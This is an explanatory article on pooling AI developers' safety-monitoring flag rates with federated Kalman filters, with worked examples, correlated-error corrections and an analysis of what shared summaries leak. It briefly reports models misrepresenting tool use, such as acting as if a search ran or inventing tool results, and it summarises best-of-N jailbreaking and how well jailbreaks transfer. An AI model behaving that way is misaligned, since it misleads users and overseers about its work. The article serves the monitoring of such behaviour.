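# Federated Kalman filtering for pooling AI monitoring signals, and what the shared estimates leak

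## Monitoring signals and the Kalman filter

Kalman filtering uses a series of noisy measurements to estimate a quantity that changes over time and can't be observed directly. Rudolf Kálmán invented it in 1960, and it is now standard in spacecraft navigation, robotics and signal processing. In the federated version, which engineers devised for aircraft navigation, several local filters each process their own measurements. They keep those measurements local and send short numerical summaries to a fusion node, the party or program that combines the summaries into one estimate.

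OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors check conversations with their released models for misuse by users and misbehaviour by the models, but each company sees only its own traffic. A rare failure or a new kind of attack may be too faint in one company's records to distinguish from chance. By combining summaries of their records, the companies might notice it sooner without sharing any conversations. Whether this is worth trying depends on whether the pooled estimate is better than the one each developer can make alone, and on what each summary reveals about the records behind it, and to whom. We know of no published trial of the scheme between AI developers, so the answers have to come from the mathematics, related systems and worked examples.

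### From raw log to flag rate

A monitoring signal is a number that a developer computes from a deployed model's raw logs, which are stored conversations or stored transcripts of an AI agent's work. The simplest is the flag rate, the number of conversations that an automatic classifier marks as a problem out of every 10,000 sampled.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline at OpenAI. The researchers drew random samples of ChatGPT conversations, removed the account identifiers and passed the text to graders. Each grader was GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions for one of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it labelled only the last reply in a conversation. The rate for each kind is the number of flagged replies divided by the number of conversations. For GPT-5.4, in March 2026, the graders flagged disallowed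 sexual content in 11.02 of every 10,000 replies, harassment in 6.34 and extremism in 0.46.

When cases are this rare, the measured rate varies by chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case only if the true rate is about 0.3 per 10,000 or higher. The true rate also changes over time. For the median category, Williams and colleagues found more variation between weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though the comparison is less clear because OpenAI also changed its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) in those weeks. The standard use of a Kalman filter is to estimate a changing quantity like this from noisy counts.

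A flag rate depends on the classifier as well as on the traffic. *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's tool for finding patterns across conversations, reports that the tool found cases where the company's safety classifiers over-triggered and others where they under-triggered. The rate also depends on where in the pipeline the developer counts flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange, and a more accurate one that uses more compute examines only the exchanges the first one flagged. A flag at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so that stage can flag more freely, and the same traffic produces two quite different flag rates. Finally, the rate depends on which conversations are sampled. OpenAI's figures exclude enterprise customers, API traffic, the Codex coding product,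 temporary chats, employees, conversations with attached files, and users who have not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

### Why the logs stay inside

Developers need raw logs to detect some kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 2026, requires 30 days' retention for the company's most capable models, even for business customers whose data it previously did not retain. Anthropic's stated reason is that some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times to see whether any version gets past the safeguards. The attacker could also spread the versions over several companies' models, and no single company would see the pattern. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can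 open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records every access. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to store a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven.

Sheahan and Carroll write that frontier labs cannot share private production data with one another, mainly because of user privacy. Contracts also limit sharing. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, classify a customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information. Courts can override these restrictions. In January 2026 a federal court upheld orders that OpenAI produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs in a copyright case, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI, which holds tens of billions of logs, had resisted. Two months later a magistrate judge told the company to produce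 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

There is less evidence that developers treat their traffic figures as trade secrets. The nearest example comes from industrial content moderation, where *SIRF* (2026) reports the order of magnitude of its model's traffic but withholds absolute volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals. It cites compliance as the reason and does not mention competition. Still, omitting the confidence intervals makes sense if volume is sensitive, because readers could use the width of an interval around a rate to estimate the number of cases behind it.

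### The filter in scalar form

The state is the hidden quantity that the filter estimates, here a developer's underlying flag rate, x, per 10,000 conversations. We assume that x changes each week by a random amount with mean zero and variance Q. The measurement, z, is the flag rate in this week's sample, which equals x plus noise with variance R. If flags occur independently, R is about 10,000·x/n for a sample of n conversations. For example, if x is about 10 and n is 50,000, R is about 2.

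From one week to the next the filter carries only two numbers, an estimate m and its variance P. It needs no history and no logs. Durrant-Whyte (2001), in *Multi Sensor Data Fusion*, sets out the cycle in matrices, and for a single drifting rate it shrinks to a few lines. In the prediction step the estimate stays put and its variance grows by the drift:

m′ = m, P′ = P + Q

Then the measurement arrives, and the update step corrects the prediction:

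K = P′ / (P′ + R)

new m = m′ + K(z − m′)

new P = (1 − K)P′

The gain K, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap between measurement and prediction goes into the new estimate. An uncertain prediction (large P′) raises the gain, and a noisy measurement (large R) lowers it.

Suppose last week's estimate was 10 flags per 10,000 conversations with variance 3, and Q is 1. The prediction for this week is 10 with variance 4. The classifier then flags 65 of 50,000 conversations, a measured rate of 13 per 10,000, with R = 2. The gain is 4/6, or two thirds, so the estimate moves two thirds of the way from 10 to 13, to 12, and its variance drops from 4 to 1.33. If the developer keeps sampling 50,000 conversations a week, the gain settles at one half and the variance after each update settles at 1, half the variance of a single week's raw flag rate. A pooled estimate needs a variance below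 1 to improve on what the developer can get from its own data.

The equations assume that the noise has mean zero, a known variance and no correlation from one week to the next. Durrant-Whyte notes that the filter still performs well when the noise is symmetric but not Gaussian (bell-shaped), but that skewed noise makes its results misleading. Counts of rare events are skewed, though only slightly when 50 flags are expected. At GPT-5.4's rate for unsafe replies about self-harm, 3.7 per 100,000, a sample of 50,000 would contain about two, and the equations become hard to trust. Flags also come in clumps when an attacker sends hundreds of near-identical prompts, so the true noise is larger than the simple formula for R gives.

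Filtering does not remove classifier error. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, by Pei, Biswas and colleagues, distinguishes precision, which is how tightly estimates cluster, from accuracy, which is how close they are to the truth. A classifier that misses half of all harmful conversations produces a steady flag rate at half the correct level, and the filter's estimate of that rate will have a small variance.

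### The information form, and why evidence adds

There is a second way to write the same estimate. Replace the variance with its inverse, the precision Y = 1/P, and replace the mean with precision times mean, y = m/P. Dividing y by Y gives the mean back. In this information form the update needs no gain:

new Y = Y′ + 1/R, new y = y′ + z/R

An example with two readings and no prediction shows why addition is the right operation. Developer A flags 65 of 50,000 conversations, a rate of 13 per 10,000 with variance 2. Developer B flags 20 of 25,000, a rate of 8 with variance 4. The example assumes that both are measuring the same underlying rate, which is far from obvious for real companies. Pei and colleagues look for the weighted average with the smallest variance. With weight α on B's reading, that variance is (1 − α)²·2 + α²·4, with no cross term because the two errors are uncorrelated. The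 minimum is at α = 1/3, where the estimate is 11.33 and the variance 1.33. The information form gives the same answer with two additions. The precisions 0.5 and 0.25 add to 0.75, the products of precision and reading, 6.5 and 2.0, add to 8.5, and 8.5/0.75 is 11.33. In this example, the two pairs of numbers give the same estimate as the full logs, which would show 85 flags in 75,000 conversations, or 11.33 per 10,000.

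Probability theory explains the result. When two readings are independent, the probability of seeing both, given some candidate rate x, is the product of their separate probabilities, and so the logarithms add. For Gaussian noise each logarithm is a quadratic in x, whose coefficients depend on the reading only through 1/R and z/R. Adding quadratics means adding their coefficients. Durrant-Whyte accordingly describes the information filter as Bayes' theorem in logarithms. A prediction is one more quadratic, and it goes into the same sum:

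| | Rate per 10,000 | Variance | Precision | Precision × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Reading A | 13 | 2 | 0.50 | 6.5 |
| Reading B | 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Combined | 11 | 1 | 1.00 | 11.0 |

Adding up each developer's own correction, K(z − m′), instead of using the information form gives the wrong estimate, because both corrections start from the same prediction and their errors are therefore correlated. In the example, A's gain is 2/3 and B's is 1/2. These sum to more than one, which gives the prediction a negative weight. If both readings were 13, the summed corrections would put the estimate at 13.5, higher than the prediction and both readings, while the information form would give 12.25.

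Adding precisions works only if the readings have independent errors. If B's reading were a copy of A's, the sum would be 1.0 when the correct precision is 0.5. The prediction step is also more complicated in this form, because drift makes old evidence less informative and reduces the precision from Y to Y/(1 + QY).

If the model's assumptions hold and the two filters run separately for many weeks, the variance of A's estimate settles at 1.0 and that of B's, whose sample is half the size of A's, settles at 1.56. A filter run on the combined readings settles at 0.76. Pooling therefore reduces B's variance by about half and A's by about a quarter.

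### What the summaries might give away, and to whom

A's summary in the example is the pair 0.5 and 6.5. It contains no text or names, but it depends on things someone may want to keep private.

The shared summaries could leak three secrets. The first is a single user's conversation, but its influence is small. One extra flag in A's sample of 50,000 moves the measured rate by 0.2 per 10,000. The second is the developer's own flag rate, from which rivals and customers could learn how often a model misbehaves or attracts abuse. OpenAI has published 20 such rates, but it chose the categories and the slice of traffic, and the rates it published in July covered two weeks in March. It would have no such choices in a weekly feed to competitors. The third is the developer's traffic volume, which could leak because every summary has two parts, one of which is precision, and precision grows with the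 number of conversations sampled.

How exposed these secrets are depends on who is looking. In the plain version of the scheme, the fusion node receives each developer's summary separately, with a name attached. Another participant receives the fused result and, because it knows its own contribution, can subtract it and study what is left. An outsider, such as a journalist reading a published chart, has only the fused result.

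## How a federated Kalman filter combines local estimates

In the earlier example with developers A and B, the prediction entered the sum once. If each developer runs its own filter, each has a copy of that prediction, so a fusion node that adds their estimates counts the old evidence once per developer. *Information-sharing approach to federated Kalman filtering* (Carlson, 1988) outlines a solution, developed for aircraft, that splits the common information among the local filters. The fusion node can then treat their estimates as independent without tracking how their errors are correlated.

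### The problem in aircraft navigation

An aircraft's inertial navigation system calculates position by adding up measured accelerations and rotations, so its errors grow with time. Other sensors correct it, such as a satellite receiver, a radar, or an altimeter that matches the ground below to a stored map. *Federated filter for fault-tolerant integrated navigation systems* (Carlson, 1988) describes a design in which each of these sensors has its own local filter, and every local filter also uses the output of the same inertial system. Carlson calls the fusion node the master filter.

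Earlier two-stage designs of this kind had a flaw, which Carlson explains in his chapter of *Aerospace Navigation Systems*, by Niemela, Kumar and colleagues (1995). The master was an ordinary Kalman filter that treated each output of a local filter as a new measurement, but each output repeated most of the information in the one before it and shared the inertial system's errors with the master's own estimate. In Carlson's example, satellite signals disappear for several minutes. The satellite filter keeps sending position estimates that contain nothing new, and the master keeps shrinking its variance as if they did. Engineers commonly worked around this by accepting an output only every 10 to 20 seconds, by which time its errors had mostly decorrelated. That was often good enough for satellite navigation, but nobody could say whether it would work with a different sensor.

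The same thing could happen with flag rates. Suppose A's classifier is offline for a month and A's filter keeps sending its latest estimate every week. A fusion node that added each report to a running total would count the same old sample four or five times.

### One cycle of the filter

Carlson's solution treats the information in the common prior as a fixed amount to divide. Local filter i receives a fraction βᵢ, its information-sharing factor, and the fractions sum to one. For a single drifting flag rate, a week goes like this:

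1. The fusion node sends every local filter its latest estimate, with mean m and variance P. Filter i adopts the mean but sets its variance to P/βᵢ, so that its precision is βᵢ/P.
2. Each local filter predicts the coming week with a drift of Q/βᵢ instead of Q, which brings its variance to (P + Q)/βᵢ.
3. Each filter updates on its own measurement zᵢ, with variance Rᵢ, in the usual way. Its precision is now βᵢ/(P + Q) + 1/Rᵢ, and its precision times mean is βᵢm/(P + Q) + zᵢ/Rᵢ.
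4. The fusion node adds up the local precisions and products to get the fused estimate.
5. The node sends the result back and the local filters reset, which means that each one discards its own estimate and takes its share of the fused one.

Carlson also lets the fusion node keep a share of the prior. In the examples here, that share is zero unless stated otherwise.

The second step is needed because the drift in the underlying rate is a single event, which every local filter's prediction misses by the same amount. *Treatment of Dependent Information in Multisensor Kalman Filtering and Data Fusion*, by Noack, Sijs and colleagues, shows that two estimates with independent errors become correlated as soon as both go through a prediction step, with a covariance equal to Q. Inflating the drift by 1/βᵢ compensates for this correlation, just as inflating the variance compensates for the shared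 prior. The textbook *State Estimation* (2026) calls the technique covariance expansion.

### An example with three developers

Suppose that last week's fused estimate, after allowing for drift, gives a prior with mean 12 flags per 10,000 conversations and variance 4. Developers A, B and C split this prior equally, so each starts with mean 12 and variance 12, which gives a precision of 0.083 and a precision times mean of 1. They then measure rates of 10, 13 and 11 with variances 1, 2 and 4, which correspond to samples of very roughly 100,000, 50,000 and 25,000 conversations. Each pair in the table lists precision, then precision times mean.

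| Developer | Share of the prior | This week's measurement | Summary sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.083, 1 | 1, 10 | 1.083, 11 |
| B | 0.083, 1 | 0.5, 6.5 | 0.583, 7.5 |
| C | 0.083, 1 | 0.25, 2.75 | 0.333, 3.75 |
| Sum | 0.25, 3 | 1.75, 19.25 | 2, 22.25 |

The fused mean is 22.25/2, or 11.125, and the variance is 1/2. A central filter with access to all the logs would start from the whole prior (0.25, 3), add the three measurements, and reach the same totals, 2 and 22.25.

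If each developer started from the whole prior instead, the precisions would sum to 2.5 and the fusion node would report a mean of 11.3 with a variance of 0.4. This variance is too small because the sum counts the prior three times. The true error variance would be 0.64, higher than the 0.5 that correct fusion achieves. An interval meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time would contain it about 88% of the time. The next week's prior would also start from the incorrect variance of 0.4.

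Forgetting to inflate the drift variance causes a similar error. After the reset, each developer holds the mean 11.125 with variance 1.5. If Q is 1, each local prediction should have variance 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, and the three predictions combine to a variance of 1.5, which is the fused 0.5 plus a drift of 1. If each developer adds only the plain Q, the local variances are 2.5 and combine to about 0.83, which includes only a third of the true drift variance.

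Dividing the prior makes each developer's own filter less accurate between fusions. In the example, C's local estimate has a variance of 3, but the variance would have been 2 if C had kept the whole prior. As Carlson points out, a reset can also leave the more accurate local filters less accurate than before, because they contribute more information than they receive. A's local variance rises from 0.92 to 1.5. This matters in a cockpit, where a local filter may have to take over, but it should matter less to a developer. A can use the fused estimate, with its variance of 0.5, for any internal purpose, as long as it doesn't feed that estimate back into the next summary at full weight.

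### Why the sum equals the central estimate

The proof takes two lines. Add up the local precisions and products from step 3, and use the fact that the sharing factors sum to one:

Σ [βᵢ/(P + Q) + 1/Rᵢ] = 1/(P + Q) + Σ 1/Rᵢ

Σ [βᵢm/(P + Q) + zᵢ/Rᵢ] = m/(P + Q) + Σ zᵢ/Rᵢ

The right-hand sides are the information-form update of one central filter that starts from the whole prediction and processes every measurement. The sharing factors drop out, so the fused estimate is the same for any division of the prior. Carlson gives the matrix version, for states with several quantities, in Niemela and colleagues. Kim and Hong (2003) prove the equivalence in *Decentralized information filter in federated form* for filters that use the information form throughout.

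The argument depends on three conditions. Each filter must apply one sharing factor to its whole prior and to the drift. The filters must fuse and reset after every measurement, because step 2 relies on every local variance starting the week at exactly P/βᵢ. The measurement errors of different developers must be independent, a condition that Carlson calls crucial. If the errors are correlated, the algebra above still holds, but the central filter on the right-hand side is no longer the correct one, so both methods give the same wrong variance.

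The fusion node can treat the local estimates as independent even though they all started from the same mean. Noack and colleagues justify this with an upper bound. Suppose the fused estimate puts weight aᵢ on filter i's copy of the prior. The copies all contain the same error, so their true contribution to the variance is (Σaᵢ)²P. The fusion node treats them as separate errors with variances P/βᵢ and computes Σaᵢ²P/βᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the computed figure is never smaller than the true one. The two are equal when the weights are proportional to the sharing factors βᵢ, as they are when the filters reset every week. Otherwise, the reported variance is too large, which is safer for a monitoring system than reporting one that is too small.

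A missing report is one such disturbance. If C sends nothing this week, A's and B's summaries sum to (1.667, 18.5), which gives a mean of 11.1 with variance 0.6. The best possible estimate from A's and B's measurements and the whole prior has variance 0.57. The node has lost C's third of the prior along with C's measurement, and the variance it reports accounts for both losses.

### What rarer resets cost

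Weekly resets require every developer to report on time and then wait for the fused result. Carlson's simplest variant drops the last step of the cycle, so the local filters run without feedback. Each starts from its share of the original prior and uses an inflated drift, and the fusion node combines their estimates whenever a fused estimate is needed.

The result is then no longer exact. A filter with precise measurements discounts its copy of the prior quickly and a filter with noisy ones does so slowly, so after a few weeks the weights no longer match the sharing factors. *Federated square root filter for decentralized parallel processors* (Carlson, 1990) shows that the loss is equivalent to ignoring one weak extra measurement at each step between fusions. The loss is negligible when the drift in a step is small compared with the variance of the estimate, but Carlson warns that it could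 be significant otherwise. He therefore describes the method as either globally optimal or "conservatively suboptimal", depending on how often the master filter runs. In his simulations of an hour of flight by a tactical aircraft, the version without resets was only slightly less accurate than a central filter.

For the three developers, skipping the resets loses very little accuracy. If Q is 1 and the measurement variances stay at 1, 2 and 4, the fused variance settles at 0.406 with weekly resets and 0.411 with none. The loss is larger when developers of very different sizes take equal shares. If a large developer has measurement variance 1, a small one has 100, each takes half of the prior, and Q is again 1, the fused variance settles at 0.61 with weekly resets. Without resets, the fusion node reports 0.69 and the true error variance is about 0.65. The large developer would get 0.62 by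 running an ordinary filter on its own data, so without resets it would be better off not taking part.

For a single rate, the fused estimate stays exact without resets if the sharing factors are proportional to the developers' measurement precisions (4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 in the three-developer example). Every local filter then has the same gain, so the weights never drift from the shares. This works only if the proportions stay the same from week to week, and anyone who learns the sharing factors also learns the developers' relative sample sizes.

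A later design, the distributed Kalman filter, makes the fused estimate exact at any reporting interval. Each node replaces its own measurement precision with the average precision over all nodes. Govaers, Charlish and Koch (2014), in *On how the distributed Kalman filter is related to the federated Kalman filter*, show that the federated filter is equivalent to a special case of the distributed filter. They also give two simulated scenarios, one with radars, where the distributed filter is more accurate.

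The drawback is that every node has to know the quality of every other node's measurements in advance. In *On Optimal Distributed Kalman Filtering in Non-ideal Situations*, Reinhardt, Noack and Hanebeck simulated 100 sensors tracking a moving object. They set up the filters assuming that 20 sensors would be broken, but 15 were. The average error along one axis was 3.8 units, compared with 0.12 for a central filter with the same working sensors. They trace this to a bias that can grow without limit and propose a correction matrix that each node updates alongside its estimate. AI developers change their sample sizes and classifiers without telling one another, so for them a small, predictable loss of precision looks better than risking this bias.

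A faulty source is also easier to detect without resets. Carlson simulated a satellite with a slow clock fault that added half a foot of error to its measured distance every second. The central filter blended the fault into its whole solution. After about 1,300 seconds, its position was wrong by 425 feet without a clear alarm, and it had begun to reject correct radar measurements because they disagreed with its corrupted estimate. In the federated filter without resets, the radar and terrain filters had received no satellite data. The master compared the three local estimates and rejected the satellite one after about 800 seconds, when the error was about 300 feet. With resets, this comparison is much weaker because the fused estimate carries one sensor's fault into all the local filters. In AI monitoring, a classifier update that slowly changes what a developer flags would be the same kind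 of fault.

### Sending the whole estimate or only the new evidence

So far each developer has sent its full local estimate, which includes its share of the prior, but it could instead send only what it measured this week. Carlson describes this as a choice between reporting "what I know now" and "what I have learned since my last report".

Under the second option, which he calls zero-reset, the fusion node keeps the entire prior (its own sharing factor is one) and the local filters start each period with no information. In the example, the node holds (0.25, 3), A sends (1, 10), B sends (0.5, 6.5) and C sends (0.25, 2.75). The totals are again 2 and 22.25. A weekly flag rate doesn't need a local filter here, since each pair is 1/R and z/R for that week's sample. Noack and colleagues describe this as the information form of an ordinary central filter. They also point out that, because the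 node needs only the sums, a participant can add its own pair to one it has received and pass on the total.

Carlson's rescale mode lies between the two. Each local filter sends part of its information, for example half, and keeps the rest for later reports.

When a local filter reports only new evidence, the fusion node adds it to its existing estimate. Full estimates from filters that don't reset must replace that estimate, because they already contain everything from earlier weeks. If the node adds them to its old total instead, it counts the earlier evidence again, as the early navigation filters did.

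Sending only new evidence suits flag rates better in most respects. The node can process developers' reports at different times, nobody has to agree on sharing factors, and the node loses none of the prior when a developer misses a week. The result is exact as long as each report covers a single step. A developer that reports monthly could keep it exact by sending four dated weekly pairs, since one monthly summary would mix measurements from before and after each week's drift. The drawback is in fault detection. Carlson rates zero-reset as no better than a central filter at finding slow faults, because the local filters keep no long-term estimates for the node to compare. A fusion node could rebuild those estimates by archiving each developer's weekly pairs, but it would then hold a history of every developer's figures in one place.

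The choice makes little difference to secrecy, because anyone who knows the prior and the sharing factors can subtract (0.083, 1) from A's full summary and recover (1, 10).

### When the measurement errors are correlated

Sharing factors work because everyone knows exactly what the local filters have in common, namely one prior and one drift. Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck (2021), in *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions*, list a third source of correlation, measurement information that reaches the fusion step by more than one route. In the simplest case, given by Noack and colleagues, one node sends its data to two neighbours, and each merges the data into its own estimate. A fourth node that combines the two estimates then unknowingly counts the first node's data twice.

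AI developers' measurement errors could be correlated even if they exchange no data. Two developers might use the same classifier, which would then misclassify the same new slang in both companies' traffic. They also have overlapping users, so if one person spends a week trying the same attack on both companies' models, both flag rates rise for a reason unrelated to the underlying rate.

Suppose A and B have measurement variances of 1 and 2, and 0.5 of each comes from the same error in a classifier they share. Without the prior, combining the two readings as if they were independent gives 11 with a reported variance of 0.67, while the true variance is 0.89. The gap widens as more developers join. For ten developers with variance 1 each, half of it from one shared classifier, the reported variance would be 0.1 and the true variance 0.55, because averaging does not reduce an error they all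 share. Pedroso, Heemels and Batista (2026), in *Consistent Distributed Cooperative Localization for Ultra Large-Scale Multi-agent Systems*, describe the same problem in large groups of vehicles or robots that locate themselves by exchanging estimates. Ignoring or underestimating the correlations makes the estimates overconfident, and tracking every correlation is infeasible in a large enough group.

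If the fusion node knows the covariance c between the two errors, it can allow for it. The best weight on B's reading is

(P_A − c) / (P_A + P_B − 2c)

which engineers know as the Bar-Shalom/Campo formula. With c = 0.5 the weight is 0.25, and the estimate is 10.75 with a variance of 0.875. The formula also shows when pooling becomes pointless. At c = 1 the weight on B is zero, and B's data adds nothing to A's.

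Covariance intersection is for the case where nobody knows c. It chooses a number ω between 0 and 1 and computes

1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B

m/P = ω·m_A/P_A + (1 − ω)·m_B/P_B

The rule applies Carlson's trick to the measurements. It inflates A's variance by a factor of 1/ω and B's by 1/(1 − ω), then combines the two as if they were independent. Noack and colleagues state that if neither input variance is too small, the output variance isn't either, for any ω and any correlation between the errors.

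With ω = ½, A and B give a mean of 11 and a variance of 1.33. Simple addition gives the same mean with half the variance. The larger variance is close to the worst case, since the true variance of that estimate would be 1.30 if the two errors were perfectly correlated. But it is also worse than the variance of 1 that A has by itself. Users of the method normally pick the ω that minimizes the output variance. For a single number, that ω is always 0 or 1, because 1/P changes linearly with ω. Here it is 1, which returns A's reading unchanged and ignores B. The precision is then 1, compared with 1.5 under simple addition, because B's contribution of 0.5 is lost.

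Covariance intersection is useful when the state has several components and the sources differ in which ones they measure well. If one radar measures an aircraft's north-south position precisely and another its east-west position, an intermediate ω gives a better overall position estimate than either radar alone. The method is poorly suited to a list of separate flag rates, because a fusion node with no information about the correlations can take each rate from whichever developer measured it most precisely.

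Radtke and colleagues agree that covariance intersection is often too conservative, and propose that each node send extra matrices from which a recipient can reconstruct the correlations. Their method accounts for correlations caused by common priors, common drift and repeated data. It assumes that the original measurement errors are independent, so it would miss correlated errors from a classifier that several nodes share. It also requires every participant to disclose more numbers.

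A better fit for flag rates is split covariance intersection, which inflates only the part of each variance that might be shared:

1/P = 1/(I_A + D_A/ω) + 1/(I_B + D_B/(1 − ω))

Here I is the part of a developer's variance that is known to be independent, such as chance variation from sampling separate conversations, and D is the part that may be correlated. In the example, I_A and D_A are both 0.5, I_B is 1.5 and D_B is 0.5. The best ω is ¾, which gives an estimate of 10.75 with variance 0.875, the same variance as if c were known exactly. The variances match because the classifier error in the example is fully shared, which is the worst case the rule guards against. If the two classifiers' errors only partly overlapped, the rule would still give a variance of 0.875, but the true variance would be lower.

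| Rule for combining A and B | Estimate | Reported variance | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's reading alone | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition, as if independent | 11 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Covariance intersection, ω = ½ | 11 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Covariance intersection, best ω | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Split covariance intersection, best ω | 10.75 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Simple addition gives a better estimate here than A's reading alone, even though the variance it reports is wrong. If the covariance between the errors were above 0.75, simple addition would give a worse estimate than A alone. Developers can use the split rule without knowing how their errors are correlated, as long as they have a believable upper limit on how much of each variance could be shared.

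## Whether flag rates from different developers can be fused

Carlson's filter works on an aircraft because every sensor measures the position of the same aircraft. AI developers each measure their own traffic with their own classifier, so the case for fusing their flag rates depends on four premises:

1. The developers' flag rates depend on one common state.
2. Each classifier measures that state without bias, or with a bias that someone can correct.
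3. The measurement errors are roughly Gaussian, with a known variance.
4. The state changes smoothly, in small random steps.

If all four conditions hold, the fused estimate is more accurate than any developer's own, as long as the fusion node accounts for correlated errors. Whether they hold depends on the signal. Some failures are easy to fix, but without a common state the developers have nothing to estimate together.

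### A shared part and an offset

Developer i's true flag rate can be written as

xᵢ = s + dᵢ

where s is the shared part, the same for every developer, and dᵢ is developer i's own offset. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak that works on every large chatbot. Users try it everywhere in the same week, s rises, and each developer's flag rate contains evidence of the rise. Calculator hacking is the opposite case. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This was a fault in one company's models, so other developers' logs would contain almost no evidence about it, and nearly the whole rate belongs in OpenAI's offset.

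Real jailbreaks fall in between. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, compared attacks and found that the most transferable one succeeded on other models about 43% of the time on average. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak is against the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. The same posted jailbreak would therefore raise different developers' flag rates by different amounts. Flags on users' attempts probably have a larger shared part than flags on harmful replies, since anyone can paste a prompt into every service but only some models will comply.

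For some kinds of misbehaviour, the offset accounts for nearly all of the difference in rates between models. Williams and colleagues measured how often a model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. The rate was 6.5 per 10,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 20.7 for GPT-5.4. Before they looked at the second figure, they had used GPT-5.4 to generate new replies in conversations from GPT-5.2's users, and found a rate of 19.8. The prompts were the same, so most of the increase must have come from the model.

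An example shows how much the shared part matters. Developers A and B each sample 100,000 conversations. At a rate of about 10 flags per 10,000 conversations, the measurement variance is 1. Before this week's data arrive, each developer's true rate has variance 4, partly from s and partly from the offset. The table gives the variance of A's estimate of its own rate.

| Part of the variance that is shared | A's data alone | A's and B's data | A's data and unlimited other developers |
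|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Half | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When half of the variance is shared, B's data reduce A's variance by only 5%. The last column gives a lower bound on A's variance. Even if other developers' data determined s exactly, A would still have to estimate its own offset from its own sample, which leaves a variance of DR/(D + R), where D is the variance of the offset.

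Ignoring the offsets can be worse than not pooling. Suppose ten developers each have measurement variance 1 and offset variance 2, and a fusion node averages their readings as if all ten measured one state. The node reports a variance of 0.1, but the average has variance 0.3 as an estimate of s. As an estimate of A's own rate, it has variance 1.9, nearly twice that of A's reading alone. The remedy is for each local filter to track s and its own offset separately and send only its evidence about s. For a single week's reading, that evidence has precision 1/(D + R) instead of 1/R.

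Adding 5 to s and subtracting 5 from every offset leaves all the measurements the same, so the data cannot determine the level of s. They can reveal changes in s if the offsets stay constant, and pooling makes a shared change easier to detect. Suppose three developers know from long experience that their rates are 9, 10 and 11, and one week they measure 11, 12 and 13, each with variance 1. Each developer alone sees a rise of two standard deviations, which chance would produce about one week in 44. The average rise is also 2, but its variance is one third, so it is 3.5 standard deviations, which chance would produce about one week in 3,800. Pooling also dilutes a rise at a single developer. If only A's rate had risen, by 3, A would have seen a rise of three standard deviations in its own data, but the average would have risen by only 1.7 standard deviations.

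### What a classifier reports

A classifier's sensitivity is the fraction of harmful conversations that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the fraction of harmless ones that it flags. The reported rate r mixes the two:

r = sensitivity · x + f · (1 − x)

Two developers with the same true rate of harmful conversations can have different flag rates because their classifiers differ. If the true rate is 10 per 10,000, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 0.05% false positive rate flags about 14 conversations per 10,000, of which 9 are harmful. A classifier with 60% sensitivity and a 0.01% false positive rate flags about 7, of which 6 are harmful. If each developer samples 100,000 conversations, the difference between the two flag rates is almost five standard errors.

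Pooled data alone cannot separate this bias from a real difference. Each developer supplies one number a week, which depends on three unknowns: the true rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Two perfect classifiers would also report 14 and 7 if those were the true rates. Waiting for the rates to change may not resolve the ambiguity. If the true rate doubles from 10 to 20 for both developers, the reports rise by 9 and 6, to 23 and 13. This could be because A's classifier is 1.5 times as sensitive as B's, or because the classifiers are equally sensitive and a new attack works 1.5 times as well on A's model.

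False positives cancel when each developer reports only changes from its own baseline. Detecting a rise shared across developers therefore takes less calibration than comparing their absolute flag rates, which requires labelled data.

With known sensitivity and false-positive rate, the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology recovers the true rate:

x = (r − f) / (sensitivity − f)

The correction turns both 14 and 7 back into 10. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' output, and estimate the two error rates from a calibration set with known labels. Developers could do the same with a shared test set of conversations that people label once. Each developer would run its classifier on the set, and the fusion node would receive corrected rates.

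The set would have to be large, because harmful conversations are so rare that a tiny false-positive rate distorts the result. In a set with 1,000 harmless conversations, the first classifier would wrongly flag 0.5 on average. The correction turns 14 into 15.6 if there are no false alarms, 4.4 if there is one, and a negative rate if there are two. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the same correction to estimate how often recommended titles exist in a catalogue. On a film data set with only three labelled examples of titles outside the catalogue, three of four corrected rates were negative.

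The first classifier's test set would need about 36,000 harmless conversations for the uncertainty it contributes to match the weekly sampling error. Measuring sensitivity takes far fewer labels, since 100 harmful examples are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points.

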